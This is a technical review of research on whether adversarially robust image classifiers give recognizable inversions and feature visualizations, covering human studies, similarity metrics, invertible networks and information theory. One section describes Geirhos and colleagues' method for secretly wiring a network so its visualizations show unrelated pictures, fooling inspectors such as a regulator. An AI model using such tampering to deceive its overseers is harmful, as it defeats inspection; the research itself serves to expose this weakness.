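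People could almost perfectly tell the standard network's inversions from the originals, wherever the images appeared. They did worse with the robust network's inversions the further the images were from the centre of gaze, but didn't fall to chance until slightly beyond 30 degrees, about one and a half hand spans at arm's length. According to the study, these inversions still look quite different from the originals when viewed directly. Performance declined similarly with images from a model of peripheral vision that keeps a scene's rough layout and local textures and scrambles the rest, which suggests that robust inversions preserve much the same things.

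In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) had people sort recovered images into 16 categories. People performed near chance on images recovered from the last layers of standard networks. They did better on images from adversarially trained networks, but still worse than on the original photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not give significantly more recognizable images.

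### A match that looks different

The crowd workers saw only images from the plain search. Nanda and colleagues compared the three objectives with LPIPS, which let them test many more networks. The table shows the percentage of recovered images that were closer to the target than to the seed under LPIPS.

| Network | Plain | Natural-looking | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 | 51.0 | 45.8 | 14.0 |
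| ImageNet, robust VGG16 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-18 | 42.0 | 46.8 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 0.0 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, robust ResNet-18 | 63.3 | 79.0 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, robust VGG16 | 0.3 | 41.4 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, standard ResNet-18 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 1.3 |

The natural-looking search raises the standard ResNet-50's score from 0% to 16% and the robust CIFAR-10 VGG16's from almost nothing to 41%. This supports the explanation for the earlier disagreement, since the same network can appear to match human judgments of similarity or not, depending on the search objective. The natural-looking search also makes networks look more alike, so Nanda and colleagues recommend the plain search for comparing them.

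A prior that favors natural-looking images can also make recovery worse. When the target was an image of random noise, the search with this prior failed to reproduce it because the prior removes fine detail. The search without a prior on the robust ImageNet ResNet-50 did much better. In forced-choice tests, people matched its results to the target 71% of the time for one kind of noise and 94% for another.

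The adversarial search is the most serious challenge to Engstrom's claim that robust representations are approximately invertible. If its scores are right, some pairs of images look different to people even though a robust network represents them almost identically. Even one such pair would rule out the strong reading of the claim, that every image with nearly the target's representation looks like the target. It would also show that people can see some of the many ways an image can change without changing its representation.

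Plain inversion therefore shows only the match that gradient descent finds. We don't know what share of a robust network's matches resemble the target, because none of these searches samples the matches evenly.

No human raters judged the adversarial images, so this result is less secure than the one for plain inversion. LPIPS both guided the search and scored its results, and a gradient search can raise LPIPS with patterns that a person would barely notice. Nanda and colleagues averaged the scores over four versions of LPIPS, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Their sample images for a robust ResNet-50 look nothing like the targets, so the effect is probably real, but a few samples can't show how often it occurs.

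LPIPS also underrates robust ImageNet networks. It matched plain inversions of the robust ResNet-50 to their targets only about half the time, while people did so almost every time. The 14% under the adversarial search could be too low for the same reason. The search objective also sums a term for the match and a term for LPIPS distance, so a larger distance can offset a slightly worse match.

The score also depends on where the adversarial search starts. When it started from much fainter noise, the robust ResNet-50's score fell from 14% to 3.5%, the same as the standard ResNet-50's. The higher score was therefore partly due to the search failing to find matches that looked different. Asking people to judge the adversarial images in a survey, and reporting how close each match was, would settle most of these doubts.

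### Architecture, augmentation and training without labels

Resistance to small attacks is not enough to make a network's inversions recognizable. On CIFAR-10, the robust VGG16 and the robust ResNet-18 classify about equally well, correctly labeling 79.8% and 80.8% of unaltered images and 48.4% and 50.9% of attacked ones. But people matched the recovered images to their targets in 38.8% of cases for VGG16 and 96.0% for ResNet-18. VGG16 also scored poorly on the LPIPS measure when Nanda and colleagues trained it with TRADES or MART, two other robust training methods.

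VGG16's weakness may be specific to CIFAR-10. Nanda and colleagues found no comparable gap between architectures on ImageNet or on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. They still list residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, as one of three ingredients of good inversions, but the evidence for this comes mostly from CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the robust VGG16, which lacks these connections, scored 95.5% with human judges, slightly higher than the robust ResNet-18, which has them.

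Nanda and colleagues also tested data augmentation, which randomly changes the training photographs, such as by flipping them, rotating them or shifting their colours. Augmentation raised the LPIPS score of a robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 30.0% to 76.5%. A robust DenseNet-121 scored about 94% with or without it, and it lowered the score of a robust Inception-V3 on CIFAR-100 from 84.8% to 69.3%.

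Standard networks stayed between 0% and 1% on CIFAR-10 even with strong augmentation that added blur and removed colour. Such augmentation also teaches a network to ignore changes that don't affect what people see in a picture, so learning to ignore them can't by itself explain why robust training works. Augmentation only samples these changes at random, while adversarial training looks for the most harmful ones.

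For the augmentation test on ImageNet, Nanda and colleagues used a form of adversarial training that takes less compute and limited the change to each pixel value to 4/255. With augmentation, the LPIPS score was 13% for ResNet-18 and 0% for ResNet-50, compared with 42% and 51% for the networks trained at an $\ell_2$ radius of 3. The limit on each pixel value probably doesn't fully explain the lower scores, because Croce and colleagues recovered recognizable images from CLIP models trained with the same limit. The use of less compute in training may also have contributed.

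Small differences between these LPIPS scores mean little. Nanda and colleagues report scores of 87%, 63% and 77% for plain inversion of the same kind of network, a robust ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary augmentation. The four versions of LPIPS also disagree, with a standard deviation of around 20 points for many networks. The difference between VGG16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is far too large for this variation to explain, and it also appeared in people's judgments.

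The last experiments used SimCLR, which learns from images without labels. It makes two altered copies of each photograph and trains the network to give them similar representations, while pushing apart the representations of different photographs. To make SimCLR robust, Nanda and colleagues added copies altered by an attack that moves the representation as far as it can, as the attack in Croce's label-free training does.

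On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with both kinds of altered copy gave the best inversions, and in the early and middle stages of training it surpassed the best robust network trained with labels. The effect therefore does not require labels, which agrees with Croce's results. Colour changes matter a great deal for SimCLR's accuracy, but dropping them hardly affected the inversions, so inversion quality can vary independently of accuracy. Under the adversarial search, however, this network also scored 0%.

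### Stretching an image while its class score stays high

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, also searched for images that differ greatly from a reference while a network's response stays nearly the same, and they had people judge the results. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, preserves a single activation, in these tests a class score such as "cup". This is a much looser condition than matching a whole representation. The researcher chooses a layer $k$ in which the new image should differ from the reference photograph $x_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the search has two goals:

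$$\text{maximize } \|a_k(x)-a_k(x_{\mathrm{ref}})\|_2 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{minimize } |s(x)-s(x_{\mathrm{ref}})|$$

Here $a_k(x)$ is the vector of activations at layer $k$, or the pixel values, and $s(x)$ is the class score. The first goal is the "stretch" and the second is the "squeeze".

The search uses no gradients, so neuroscientists could also apply it to cells in a living brain. A generator trained on natural images turns codes of 4,096 numbers into images, and the program tries 50 codes at a time. It ranks one image above another if the first is at least as good on both goals and better on one. If neither image meets that condition, it ranks the one whose class score is closer to the reference's higher. It then draws new codes from the region around the best 30%, for up to 500 rounds.

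Tausani and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained at an $\ell_2$ radius of 3. Stretching the pixel values mostly changed brightness and contrast. Stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, while stretching a late convolutional layer tended to change the viewpoint or add copies of the object.

The human test used photographs from 12 ImageNet classes and stretched versions of each. Twenty-five people saw each image for 50 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and then chose one of the 12 classes. At every depth, they recognized the robust network's images more often than the standard network's. But for the robust network, recognition fell from pixels to the middle layer, and again from the middle layer to the late layer. For the standard network, images from the late layer were the easiest to recognize, and recognition did not differ significantly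 between images from pixels and the middle layer.

Tausani and colleagues gave the same task to six robust and six standard networks of various architectures. The table shows the average percentage that these observer networks classified correctly.

| Stretched layer | Images from the robust ResNet-50: robust observers | Same images: standard observers | Images from the standard ResNet-50: robust observers | Same images: standard observers |
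|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 93.6 | 84.3 | 22.4 | 39.7 |
| Middle | 85.7 | 72.2 | 25.6 | 47.6 |
| Late | 88.8 | 72.1 | 63.6 | 77.9 |

Tausani and colleagues call the decline for the robust network substantial and conclude that this kind of adversarial training fails to make high-level invariances more interpretable, but these figures support a milder conclusion. From pixels to the late layer, accuracy on the robust network's images falls by 5 points for robust observers and 12 for standard ones. Accuracy on the standard network's images rises by about 40 points for both kinds of observer, which is the main reason the robust network's advantage shrinks with depth. At the late layer, the standard observers were more accurate on the standard network's images, but the robust observers and people were not.

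Part of the standard network's improvement may come from the search reaching higher class scores, since images with higher scores may be easier to recognize. In a related experiment with 77 classes, the search stopped early once at least 90% of its candidates scored as high as the best photograph in ImageNet's training set. On the standard network, 13% of runs stopped early when the search stretched pixels and 94% when it stretched the late layer. Higher scores can't explain the robust network's decline, because its share of runs that stopped early also rose with depth, from 37% to 78%.

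With ordinary inversion of the same robust network, the observers classified about 99% of the images correctly at all three depths. In the late layer, the inverted images were on average 8 units from the reference photograph and the stretched ones were 406 units away, while two photographs of the same class are typically 239 units apart. As in Nanda's experiments, a search that stays close to the target's representation makes a robust network look better than one that pushes away from it.

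However, the stretched images don't directly count against invertibility. They match the reference's class score but not its representation, and a good classifier should give high "cup" scores to many different-looking cups. The only problem is that some are hard to recognize as cups. The generator probably makes this problem look smaller, because it restricts the search to fairly natural images. Even the standard network's images lacked the usual high-frequency noise.

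The decline with depth also appeared in robust versions of ResNet-18 and VGG16, but not in a ResNet-50 trained with a limit of 4/255 on the change to each pixel value. Other networks trained with that limit classified the ResNet-50's stretched images at least as well at greater depth. That comparison involved no people, so it may only show that networks with similar training share the same invariances.

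### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, asked people to choose class labels for generated images rather than to judge recovered photographs. They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, two at a time, and searched BigGAN's codes for images that the two classifiers confidently assigned to different classes. One might label an image "lion", for example, and the other "race car". For each of 1,008 such images, ten of the 60 participants chose between the two labels.

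Each classifier agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers and a person could agree with only one. One classifier could still have agreed with people much more often than the others, but none did. The majority choice of an image's other viewers predicted an individual's answer at least 85% of the time, so people were not guessing.

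Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, give a fairer measure of the gap between classifiers and people. On average, these classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 did not agree with people more often.

Reznik and colleagues' explanation for the gap is that adversarial training constrains the network only within a small radius around natural images, and the generated images lie outside that radius. Most of the images that an inversion search passes through, starting from noise, also lie outside it, so the training does not guarantee that the search will end at an image resembling the target.

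## Do the pictures help people predict what a unit responds to?

A clear picture of a unit can still mislead people about what the unit does. Engstrom and colleagues matched such pictures to real photographs, so readers could already see what the unit responds to. In a stricter test, people study the pictures without those photographs and then predict which of two new photographs activates the unit more.

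### Predicting activations on a standard network

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran this test on GoogLeNet, the network for which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had developed their visualizations. Each unit was a channel, averaged over all positions. Participants saw two ImageNet photographs, one with a very high activation and one with a very low activation, and had to pick the one with the high activation. Guessing would score 50%. Participants usually had nine reference images with very high activations and nine with very low ones to help them choose. These were either synthetic images made with Olah's regularized method or other ImageNet photographs.

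The ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. They also answered 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. Without references, they did little better than chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, scores fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs when participants saw just one strongly activating reference image. People familiar with neural networks did no better than laypeople. Using units that looked especially interpretable instead of random ones made no significant difference either, so selective publication of attractive units doesn't explain the result.

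The test favours photographs in one way, because the references and the correct answer come from the same dataset and both activate the unit strongly. If a unit responds to dogs' ears, both will usually show whole dogs, and a participant can match the dogs without knowing that the ears matter. Synthetic images are supposed to separate the ears from the dog, but doing so doesn't raise their score on this test.

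In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test whether the pictures help people predict what a unit responds to. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a 90 by 90 pixel square covered up. One copy had the square where it lowered the activation most, and the other had it where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. Both copies show the same scene, so participants could not answer just by recognizing an object in it, such as a dog.

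The experiment again used GoogLeNet, with 50 crowd workers for each kind of reference. Workers were right 60% of the time without references and about 67% of the time with synthetic images. With photographs they were right 66% to 67% of the time, whether the researchers showed the photographs unaltered, mixed them with synthetic images or blurred everything except the most important patch. Synthetic images helped somewhat but had no clear advantage over photographs, even on a task that should have suited them.

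### The robust ResNet-50

Both studies used one standard network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated Borowski's test on nine networks, including a standard ResNet-50 and one adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ limit. They picked 84 units from each network by choosing a layer at random and then a unit within it. Thirty crowd workers judged each unit with each kind of reference. The full dataset has more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed the attention and reliability checks.

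With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. With synthetic images, people did significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one, and better than on every other network tested this way except GoogLeNet. The researchers call the gain over the standard ResNet-50 substantial, but they plot the averages without printing exact values. Photographs were still far more helpful than synthetic images, even for the robust network.

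This comparison is better controlled than the one in the MIT paper. It kept the architecture and the search the same, chose units at random, and had people use the pictures rather than say whether they liked them. It is good evidence that adversarial training makes synthetic images more informative.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel built on Olah's regularized method. They added a term that makes the nine images of a unit differ from one another, and gave it the largest weight at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. They describe no separate procedure for the robust network, so its score shows that robustness helps even when the search has regularizers. The experiment does not test the claim that robust networks need no image prior, and images from a search without regularizers might do better or worse.

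The scores with photographs also help test whether adversarial training makes the units themselves simpler. If it made each unit respond to one recognizable thing, the photographs that most activate a unit should have more in common, and people should find them easier to match. The study found no clear gain in these scores, so adversarial training may produce better pictures of units that still respond to just as many different things. However, the researchers chose the number of units to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so they could have missed a smaller gain. They also tested units from many layers, while Engstrom and colleagues visualized the penultimate one.

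### Less extreme photographs

All these scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which the two photographs have nearly the highest and lowest activations in the whole dataset. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also tested people on a harder version, using units from the standard ResNet-50 and from a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method. They kept the same references but had people judge photographs with less extreme activations, beginning at the 99th percentile. Even this small change lowered scores sharply. With synthetic references, people did hardly better than chance.

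The researchers found that the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. A separate peak could have meant that a unit responds to one thing at its very highest activations and to something else just below them, which would make the harder task unfair. The more likely explanation is that people can learn little from extreme images about how a unit responds to ordinary ones.

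This is a problem for the search for spurious cues, which applies labels based on a robust unit's most extreme images to thousands of other photographs. Singla and Feizi's check on 65 photographs per unit only partly addresses this. The harder prediction task did not include the robust network, so it's unclear whether people can better predict how its units respond to less extreme images.

### Replacing the participants with a similarity measure

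Human tests are expensive. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the task with DreamSim, a measure of image similarity fitted to human judgments. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the reference images with high and low activations, and let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the two photographs to be judged. If $s(q,E)$ is the average similarity between a photograph and a set of references, the estimated probability of a correct answer is

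$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a small share of the human data. The probability is high when the strongly activating photograph looks more like the high references and the other photograph looks more like the low ones. A unit's score is the average over 20 such tasks.

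With photographs as references, this score had a correlation of 0.80 with the human score across units. Because the human data are noisy, even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82. The researchers also used the score to pick new units that should be very easy or very hard, and results from 236 new participants matched those predictions.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, again using photographs. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet's was the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower. The robust ResNet-50 is less accurate than the standard one, so by this trend it should score higher, but it appears to score lower. This fits the finding that robustness didn't clearly help people when they were shown photographs.

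Layers that were wide compared with the rest of their network tended to have higher scores, as we would expect from superposition. But Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel caution that width may correlate with other properties, such as depth.

For synthetic references, they compared the automated score only with existing human data. The correlation across networks was 0.95, and the human averages in their plot range from roughly 55% to 75%. The same method could score images from a plain search for every unit of a robust and a standard ResNet-50, which would directly test the claim about priors. People would still need to check a sample, because DreamSim relies on neural networks and so, like LPIPS, is weak on images made by gradient search.

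Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues had earlier automated the task with LPIPS in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023). Their version's results agreed only moderately with people's, and mainly in the early layers of a ResNet-50. They also scored directions in a layer by how similar the five most activating photographs were to one another. In an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, directions found by clustering the activations scored higher than single units. Tests of single units may therefore underestimate how much of a network people could understand. This is also a reason to look for spurious cues along directions, as Neuhaus and colleagues did.

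### Networks altered to give false pictures

A low score in these tests means that the pictures are hard to use. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that pictures can also be clear but unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs. They deliberately built networks with this problem by adding a few units to an ordinary network.

Suppose that unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to donuts. The altered network also contains a small classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a visualization search. Three new units combine them:

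$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C$$

The constant $k$ is larger than any activation of $D$ or $F$. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so $B$ is zero, $C$ equals $F$, and $A$ responds to feathers. During a visualization search, $E = 0$, so $C$ is zero, $B$ equals $D$, and $A$ responds to donuts. Visualizing $A$ therefore produces a picture of a donut, although $A$ does not respond to donuts in photographs.

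The classifier's task is easy because the search starts from noise and never produces an image that looks like a photograph. It classified 99.49% of new images correctly. Geirhos and colleagues added this circuit to every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer and could then shuffle the pictures among the units, or make the pictures show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

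Another method needs no classifier. Visualization usually drives a unit's activation well above the level any photograph produces, so the researchers added filters that have no effect below that level but dominate the search above it. In one layer of a standard ResNet-50, all 512 units then gave nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy. The method also worked when the search started from a photograph.

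Geirhos and colleagues repeated both tests on a robust ResNet-50, trained with a limit of 4/255 on the change to each pixel value. The classifier made for GoogLeNet recognized the robust network's visualizations with 99.19% accuracy without retraining, so by the argument above, the donut circuit would work there too. Visualizations and photographs produced more similar activations in the robust network, and for some units a photograph produced the highest activation. They therefore let the silent filters switch on at a lower level, based on the 99th percentile of activations for photographs. The visualizations again became nearly identical, and the network's accuracy fell from 63.92% to 63.78%.

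So robustness doesn't protect against deliberate tampering. This matters if, for example, a regulator uses visualizations to inspect a network that a company has supplied. Successful tampering isn't evidence that ordinary training creates such circuits. The smaller gap in activations favours robust networks, since it means their synthetic images push units less far outside the normal range.

### Do pictures and photographs activate the same units?

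To find out whether pictures and photographs also part ways in an unaltered network, Geirhos and colleagues visualized class scores in GoogLeNet, where the correct answer is known. A good picture for the "cat" score should activate the earlier layers in much the same way as photographs of cats do. For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation $s$ between the activations of two images and put it on a common scale:

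$$\frac{s_{\text{picture}} - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{picture}}$ compares a visualization with photographs of its class, $s_{\text{same}}$ compares photographs of one class with each other, and $s_{\text{different}}$ compares photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means the visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and a value of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

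The value was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Synthetic images are unusual inputs, so the researchers checked whether any unusual image would give this result. They compared photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. In most layers, photographs of the same class in these collections were still more similar to each other than the visualizations were to ImageNet photographs of their class. Unfamiliar content alone therefore does not explain the low values.

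Geirhos and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. Their correlation compares activations position by position, while visualizations often fill the whole frame with copies of a pattern. A picture covered in cats' paws could activate the same channels as a photograph of a cat but in different places, and the correlation would be low. Averaging each channel's activations over all positions before correlating them would show how much of the measured difference between visualizations and photographs comes from layout.

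Geirhos and colleagues ran this check only on GoogLeNet, with Olah's regularized method and ten classes. The check would be easy to repeat on a robust and a standard ResNet-50, with both plain and regularized searches. If robust networks give more faithful pictures, their values should rise in earlier layers. A high value would still not prove that a picture is right. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where cows always stand on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check without showing that the unit ignores cows.

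### What the highest and lowest points can guarantee

The paper ends with a mathematical argument that applies to any search for the strongest response. Let $f(x)$ be a unit's activation for image $x$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Geirhos and colleagues assume a perfect search, which finds the images with the highest and lowest activations and gives both values, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. They ask how well anyone could then predict the activation for other images.

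Always guessing the value halfway between the two extremes is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no method can guarantee anything better. For any prediction method and any unit $f$, there is another possible unit $f'$ with the same extremes for which the prediction $\hat f$ fails:

$$\max_x \left| f'(x) - \hat f(x) \right| \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

Along a straight line from the image with the lowest activation to the one with the highest, one unit could stay at its minimum until halfway and then climb, while another could reach its maximum by halfway and stay there. Both units give the same pictures because they have the same extremes, but their activations at the halfway point differ by the full range, so any single prediction there is wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

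Knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network doesn't help, because networks can compute both of these functions. Knowing that the function never decreases, or that it consists of straight pieces, doesn't help either. A related theorem shows that a correct answer can't be guaranteed even for the simpler question of whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Among the types of function the researchers considered, full guarantees are possible only for constants and straight lines in one variable.

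Robust networks might seem to escape through one of the cases in the paper. If an activation can change by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between images, then images near the maximum must also have high activations. An image $x$ is certain to be closer to the maximum than to the minimum if

$$\|x - x_{\max}\| < \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2L}$$

Robustness goes along with a smaller $L$, which makes this region larger, but the region is still tiny compared with the distances between images. Suppose a unit needs a change of length 20 to go from its minimum to its maximum, over six times the training radius of 3.0. The region then has a radius of 10. An ImageNet-sized image whose pixel values all differ from the picture by 0.1 is 39 away, so hardly any photograph falls inside. Adversarial training also doesn't enforce such a limit, because it restricts changes in the loss near training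 photographs, not changes in single units near a synthetic image.

The theorem is consistent with the human tests, in which people did better than chance, because it rules out guaranteed success but not success in particular cases. Real units come from training on photographs, and the misleading alternatives may be rare among them. The theorem also considers the worst error over all possible images, including noise, while a user mostly wants to predict responses to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often trained networks contain units that mislead people. Their argument also applies to explanations that consist of the most activating photographs, so it doesn't explain why photographs did better in the human tests.

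The theory suggests that simpler functions should be easier to understand from their extremes. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units with human scores from the 2023 study. Starting from photographs that strongly activate a unit, they measured how much the gradient turned between the first steps of the search. Units whose gradients turned less were easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the human score. The relationship weakened when they included later steps, and another measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, was unrelated to the score. They call this evidence preliminary. It may explain the robust ResNet-50's better score with synthetic images, since some robust training methods, such as the one by Qin and colleagues, explicitly make the loss more linear around each photograph. Measuring the same angles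 in the robust and standard ResNet-50s would show whether their units differ in this way.

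## Is an invertible representation a better one?

Engstrom and colleagues treat successful inversion as a sign of quality. Because the search recovered even kaleidoscope patterns from a network trained on animals, they conclude that robust networks learn general, high-level features. The recovery shows that the representation keeps the layout of the patterns, but a representation can keep an image without organizing it usefully.

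In the extreme case, the representation is the image's raw pixels. Inversion is then perfect, but a photograph of a dog may lie closer to one of a chair than to another photograph of the same dog. Unlike raw pixels, a ResNet-50's representation is compressed, from 150,528 pixel values to 2,048 numbers, but compression doesn't guarantee high-level features either. A colour thumbnail of 26 by 26 pixels takes 2,028 numbers, and gradient descent would recover a blurry but recognizable version of any target from it, including a kaleidoscope pattern, with no image prior. Thumbnails are also stable, because averaging neighbouring pixels shrinks any small change to the image.

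A thumbnail would fail two of Engstrom's other tests, interpolation and feature visualization. Mixing two thumbnails gives a double exposure, and maximizing one of a thumbnail's 2,028 numbers only brightens a small square. Engstrom's results on these two tests are therefore better evidence of high-level features than the inversions are.

### Networks that lose nothing

Some networks classify well even though their layers lose nothing. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, describe a network built from blocks that each split their input into two halves, $a$ and $b$. Leaving out some reshuffling of positions, a block and its inverse are

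$$a' = b, \quad b' = a + F(b) \qquad\Longleftrightarrow\qquad b = a', \quad a = b' - F(a')$$

$F$ is a stack of ordinary convolutions and doesn't need an inverse, because the block passes $b$ on unchanged and the inverse can recompute $F(b)$ and subtract it. To shrink the grid without losing information, an i-RevNet moves neighbouring values into separate channels instead of pooling them as an ordinary network would.

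On ImageNet, an i-RevNet with 29 million weights had an error rate of 26.7%, compared with 24.7% for a ResNet-50 of similar size. A version with 181 million weights matched the ResNet. The smaller i-RevNet could rebuild photographs from its last convolutional layer with a relative error of about three parts in a million. It loses information only at the end, when it averages each channel over all positions. This reduces 150,528 numbers to 3,072, from which it computes the class scores.

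Engstrom and colleagues cite i-RevNet for their remark that interpolation fails in exactly invertible networks. The i-RevNet paper is less negative, describing the intermediate images as noisy but mostly recognizable. It also reports that some changes, such as rotation in depth, seemed to follow a straight line in the representation.

The paper also shows that an exact inverse can exist even when it would be hard to find by search. Jacobsen and colleagues measured how strongly the last layer responds to small changes around a typical photograph. The 1,000 most influential directions of change accounted for 80% of the total squared response. On average, the layer responds about 24 times as strongly to a change in one of these directions as to an equal change in one of the other 149,528. Most changes to the image therefore hardly affect the output that a gradient search would try to match.

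A second network shows that a classifier can ignore most of what an invertible representation contains. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, made the whole network invertible by using 1,000 of its output coordinates, $z_s$, as the class scores. The classifier ignores the remaining coordinates, $z_n$. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, slightly better than a ResNet-18's. They then combined the class scores of one photograph with the remaining coordinates of another and ran the network backwards:

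$$x^{*} = F^{-1}\big(z_s(x_1),\, z_n(x_2)\big)$$

where $F$ now stands for the whole network. The resulting image looked like $x_2$ but had exactly the class scores of $x_1$. The network keeps everything about an image, but its answer depends on a part that has little to do with what a person sees. A gradient search on a standard ResNet-152 gave similar results, so the problem isn't specific to invertible networks. The researchers partly blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence for the label but not for using all of it.

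### The information bottleneck

Many researchers expect a good classifier to discard whatever its task does not require. Naming one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits of information, and naming one of nine animal groups takes just over 3. The information bottleneck turns this expectation into an objective. For an image $x$ with label $y$, it looks for the representation $z$ that minimizes

$$-I(z;y) + \beta\, I(z;x)$$

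Here $I$ is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The first term rewards information about the label, the second penalizes information about the image, and $\beta$ sets their relative weight.

Robust networks seem to contradict this theory. They ignore faint signals and lose accuracy, which suggests that they discard more information than standard networks do, yet the search recovers more from them. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, try to resolve the contradiction by arguing that the representation still contains the details but the classifier doesn't use them.

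The linear readout could explain this. With nine classes, the scores are nine weighted sums of the 2,048 activations, so the representation can change in at least 2,039 independent directions without changing any score. A network could store the layout of a kaleidoscope pattern in those directions without affecting its answers. This can't be the full explanation, because learned decoders also recover colours and backgrounds from class scores alone.

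To measure what a classifier uses, Terzi and colleagues adopt a definition from Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*. Ordinary mutual information is no help here. A trained network computes $z$ from $x$ without any randomness, which can make the measure infinite. Achille and colleagues therefore imagine adding noise to the weights. The amount depends on Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in some quantity alters a probability distribution. If changing a weight hardly alters the predicted label probabilities, its Fisher information is low and it receives a lot of noise. Effective information is what the representation still reveals about the image under this noise:

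$$I_{\mathrm{eff}}(x;z) = I\big(x;\, f_{w+n}(x)\big), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\, \beta F_w^{-1}\big)$$

Here $f_w$ computes the representation using weights $w$, $F_w$ is the Fisher information matrix of the weights, and $\beta$ now sets the noise level. If noise wipes out a detail but barely affects the labels, the classifier was probably not using that detail.

### How adversarial training reduces effective information

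With noise in the network, an image no longer has a single representation but a distribution of possible ones. A small change $\delta$ to the image shifts this distribution by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{T} S\, \delta$, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. $S$ is the sensitivity matrix. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in which the image can change, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ give the strength of the response in each direction. For changes of length $\varepsilon$ to an image with $n$ pixel values, the shift is

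$$\text{worst case: } \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\lambda_1 \qquad\qquad \text{random change, on average: } \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2n}\sum_i \lambda_i$$

An attacker puts the whole change into the most sensitive direction, while random noise spreads it over all directions. For a ResNet-50, at most about 2,048 of the 150,528 eigenvalues can differ from zero. Even if those 2,048 were all equal, the attack would shift the distribution 73.5 times as much as random noise of the same length. Adversarial training therefore directly penalizes the largest eigenvalue, while training with random noise barely penalizes it.

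Achille and colleagues link sensitivity to effective information through the formula

$$I_{\mathrm{eff}}(x;z) \approx H(x) - \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{(2\pi e)^k}{|S|}\right]$$

where $H(x)$ measures the variety of the images, $k$ is a number of dimensions, and $|S|$ is the determinant, which is the product of the eigenvalues. When the eigenvalues shrink, so does the effective information. Terzi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training compresses images much as the information bottleneck requires, even though the representation can still be inverted.

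### Where the argument is weak

The expression for the shift holds only for very small changes, but an inversion search can move an image a distance of tens or hundreds. Also, the determinant is the product of all the eigenvalues, so lowering the largest one reduces effective information only if the others do not rise to compensate.

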